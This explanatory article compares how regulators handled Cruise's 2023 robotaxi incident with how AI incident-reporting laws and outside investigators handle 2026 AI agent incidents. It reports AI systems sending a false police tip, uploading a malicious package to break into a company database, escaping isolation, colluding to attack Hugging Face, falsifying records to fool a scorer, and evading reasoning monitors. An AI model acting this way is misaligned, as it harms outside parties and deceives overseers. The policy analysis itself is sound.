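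Cruise and General Motors hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to find out what had gone wrong in the company's dealings with regulators. Its lawyers interviewed 88 people and reviewed more than 200,000 documents. Their report, which Cruise published in January 2024, concluded that staff had played the full video, or tried to, but that a poor internet connection had probably kept officials from seeing it properly. Staff relied on the video to show the dragging and didn't point it out. The lawyers found no evidence that anyone had set out to deceive the regulators, and blamed poor leadership, bad judgement and an "us versus them" attitude towards officials.

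In November 2024, Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report to influence a federal investigation, and it paid a $500,000 fine under a deferred prosecution agreement. It had already agreed to pay $1.5 million to NHTSA and $112,500 to the Public Utilities Commission.

In December 2024, General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business, on which it had spent more than $10 billion. It cited growing competition and the cost of expanding, so the suspension wasn't the only cause. But by then Cruise had lost more than a year of driverless service, and it never regained its California driverless permits. Losing those permits cost General Motors far more than the fines, which came to about $2.1 million.

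Cruise needed a permit to operate, so the DMV could suspend it within weeks without having to prove in court that the cars were dangerous. The suspension also depended on evidence that Cruise didn't fully control. The woman was under the car when firefighters arrived, the car's cameras had recorded the dragging, and another agency had seen enough to tell the DMV. If she had walked away and the only record had been a log on Cruise's servers, the DMV might never have known what to ask for.

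### What AI developers must report

Existing American laws require developers of the most powerful AI models to report serious incidents, but none requires a permit to test an AI agent.

| Rule | Deadline for reporting | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury | January 1, 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | 72 hours | January 1, 2027 |
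| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | 15 days, or 10 for a death and 2 for a disruption of critical infrastructure | August 2, 2026, but with the main duties for most of these systems postponed to December 2027 |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | "Without undue delay"; the code of practice sets limits of 2 to 15 days | August 2, 2025, with fines possible a year later |

The California law covers models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a developer must report four kinds of "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services:

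- someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) without permission, and this results in death or injury
- a "catastrophic risk" materialises and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

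A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of several listed things, such as carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight.

This is a high threshold. An analysis for the California Assembly lists the changes that weakened the bill before it passed. One limited some kinds of incident to those that cause harm, and another cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Under the final text, a developer would not have to report the theft of a frontier model's weights if nobody got hurt.

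The public won't see the reports either, because SB 53 exempts them from California's public records law. From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services will publish an annual summary with the companies' names removed. NHTSA, by contrast, publishes crash reports under each company's name, which allowed outside researchers to study Waymo's reports.

Large developers must also send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their own models internally. That could matter for incidents like those of 2026, most of which happened before the public was involved, but these summaries are confidential too.

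New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, after negotiating changes that brought its definitions close to California's. The version the legislature had passed was broader and would have covered a model that acted without a user's request, if this provided evidence of an increased risk of critical harm.

The EU's definition of a serious incident includes harm short of catastrophe. It covers any incident in which an AI system directly or indirectly causes a death, serious harm to someone's health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. If one happens during a real-world test under Article 60, the developer must report it and either fix the problem immediately or suspend the test. The national authority can also order the test to stop. That power is closer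 to the DMV's than anything in American AI law, but it applies only to the few systems that Article 60 covers.

A voluntary code of practice describes how developers of the most powerful general-purpose models can meet their duties under the Act. It gives them five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving the model, including a cyberattack. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed the code.

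### The police tip and the malicious package

Neither law then in force would have required Anthropic to report the false tip that Claude Haiku 4.5 sent to the Philadelphia police. The tip hurt nobody and posed no risk of catastrophe, so it falls outside all four categories in California's SB 53. Haiku 4.5 is also one of Anthropic's smaller models and may not have been trained with enough computing power for SB 53 to cover it. The EU's rules wouldn't have applied unless the tip had caused real harm, for example if detectives had acted on it and violated an innocent person's rights. The RAISE Act, like SB 53, wouldn't require a report.

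The malicious package that Claude Mythos 5 uploaded to a public software library is a harder case. The model used it to get into a security company's database. SB 53's list includes cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, and this was one. But nothing suggests it could have caused $1 billion in damage or dozens of injuries. The deception category doesn't fit either, since Anthropic reports that Claude never tried to conceal what it did. So SB 53 probably didn't require a report, and the RAISE Act probably wouldn't have either.

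The European code would probably have required Anthropic to report the breach within five days, if the breach counts as serious and the model falls under the EU's rules. Anthropic found the case on July 24, so the deadline would have been July 29, one day before it told the public. The code doesn't define "serious" precisely, and a developer could argue that a package available for about an hour wasn't a serious breach.

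California's response to a bigger case supports this reading of its law. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that the state said OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face didn't meet the reporting threshold. Arguably it did, because the outside researchers who investigated the attack found that some agents had falsified parts of the record of their actions, which sounds like the fourth category. OpenAI could reply that the agents did this on a small scale, to fool an automated scorer, and that it didn't show a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

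The deadlines also start only when an incident is discovered, so a developer that doesn't search its records has nothing to report. Anthropic didn't find its January case until August. It also tested new monitors that look for sabotage and recklessness in a model's written reasoning, but they would have missed the malicious package because Mythos 5's reasoning led them to treat its surroundings as simulated. California's old disengagement rule had a similar weakness.

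### Enforcement without a permit

SB 53 lets California's attorney general seek penalties in court, but it is still unclear how the state will use this power. In February 2026, a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking the law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI disputed this, and the attorney general's office told Fortune (2026) that it couldn't confirm or deny an investigation.

After the Hugging Face attack, California Attorney General Rob Bonta announced an investigation, and on November 16, 2026, he sued OpenAI. According to CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026), the complaint accuses the company of testing models it knew to be dangerous, in a flawed environment and without proper oversight. The state also alleges that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages,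 and held back details of "the full universe of incidents known to the company". No court has yet ruled on these allegations.

Bonta has less leverage over OpenAI than the DMV had over Cruise in 2023. The DMV suspended Cruise 22 days after the collision, which gave Cruise a strong reason to cooperate. The lawsuit came almost four months after OpenAI's disclosure, and OpenAI can keep testing while the case goes on. Mission Local reports that members of Congress have also asked for key records, "to little avail".

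A stronger law might have helped. SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required outside audits. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode told Mission Local that the bill could have led to measures against this kind of incident, though Encode is not neutral, having campaigned for such laws and co-sponsored SB 53. An auditor might have questioned the package service through which OpenAI's agents had already escaped in May. But audits often happen once a year, and the fault lasted only weeks, so an audit could have missed it.

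### Who investigates

The US has a separate investigator for crashes, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which doesn't regulate carmakers and can't fine them or ban their cars. It determines the probable cause of an accident and recommends changes. It can compel companies to hand over evidence, and their engineers may help gather facts but don't help write the conclusions. In 2018 the NTSB removed Tesla from the investigation of a fatal crash because the company had published details early. The NTSB took 20 months to report on the Uber crash in Tempe, and it examined Uber's management as well as the car's software.

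No equivalent body exists for AI, so developers decide whether to allow outside investigations. Anthropic signed an agreement for METR, the best-known outside investigator, to investigate its four hacking cases. The agreement runs for eight weeks, and both sides can extend it. METR can see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and employees may share confidential information with it.

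METR has already published an investigation of OpenAI's incident. For *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had been communicating, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. The agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test's scoring worked, not to steal the answers. The outside researchers thus added something missing from OpenAI's first account, which said the models were looking for the test's answers.

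The visit was planned to last only two days, but OpenAI invited the researchers back twice after they raised questions and pointed out that their data were incomplete. It gave them about 1,300 transcripts, too many for three people to read, so they relied heavily on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. They didn't examine the earlier escape during training, the damage to OpenAI's own systems, or how OpenAI had responded. An NTSB investigation would normally cover all three, and the earlier escape seems especially important because it shows the company had a warning.

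METR took no payment for the work, though it accepted about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for its analysis. Wijk and colleagues are unusually open about a different pressure. They knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and they say this affected some of their editing decisions, though they stand by their conclusions. The NTSB doesn't face this pressure, because a carmaker can't refuse to let it investigate.

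Two other METR reports show that developers also keep some control over what investigators publish. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was written under terms that allowed Anthropic to veto the whole review. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) was based on better access but lost more of its evidence.

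| Investigation | What the investigators could see | Who could remove material |
|---|---|---|
| NTSB on Tempe | Evidence it could compel Uber to provide | NTSB decided what to publish |
| Wijk and colleagues on OpenAI | About 1,300 transcripts, in six days on site | OpenAI could redact anything not already public |
| Jurkovic and colleagues on Anthropic | Anthropic's internal risk report | Anthropic could veto or redact, but removed nothing |
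| METR on Anthropic's use of AI in research | Confidential evidence | Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative |

In the last case, Anthropic said it wanted to protect information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still share its main conclusions and say where it had relied on information it couldn't disclose. That is much better than an unexplained gap, but readers have to take those conclusions partly on trust.

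Platformer points out that no law required OpenAI to disclose as much as it did. The company deserves some credit for that, but a less willing developer could keep quiet. According to The Decoder, METR has called on AI companies to log such incidents systematically and to have independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the company's own investigation.

### Outside evaluators and a power to block

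Some developers have begun to give outside evaluators access before anything goes wrong. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company has started giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. It argues that evaluators need to understand how tests of AI models can mislead, and that they need to be independent, which includes owning no shares in the company they evaluate. On November 16, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) considers them credible choices but argues that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

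A company can withdraw voluntary access when it becomes inconvenient. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed legislation that would make much of this compulsory. Developers of the most advanced models would have to assess the models' risks, submit to outside testing and accept evaluators inside the company. Amodei opposes a general pause, but under his proposal the government could block risky training, and developers would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

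The blocking power would come closest to the DMV's, because the government could stop a developer without winning a lawsuit. But it applies to training, and most of the 2026 accidents happened while developers were testing already trained models. A rule that covered only training might have let the government act on OpenAI's first escape in May, which involved agents in training, but not on Anthropic's hacking exercises or the police tip. Inspectors would also need enough access to know when to use the power. Some of the organisations that Claude broke into noticed nothing, whereas in San Francisco a badly injured woman and a car's cameras provided the evidence against Cruise.

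David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios. The worry is that leading companies will support rules that newcomers can't afford to follow, and then help to write them. California's mileage requirements for self-driving cars are a mild example, because large fleets meet them much faster than small ones.

The strength of the objection depends on the rule. Reporting an incident costs little, and a small developer with few incidents would file few reports. Permanent outside evaluators are expensive, but lawmakers can exempt smaller companies, as SB 53 does by reserving its heaviest duties for frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A power to block training is more vulnerable to capture. Officials would have to judge which training is too risky, and most people who know enough to advise them work for or depend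 on access to the companies that would gain if a rival had to stop training.
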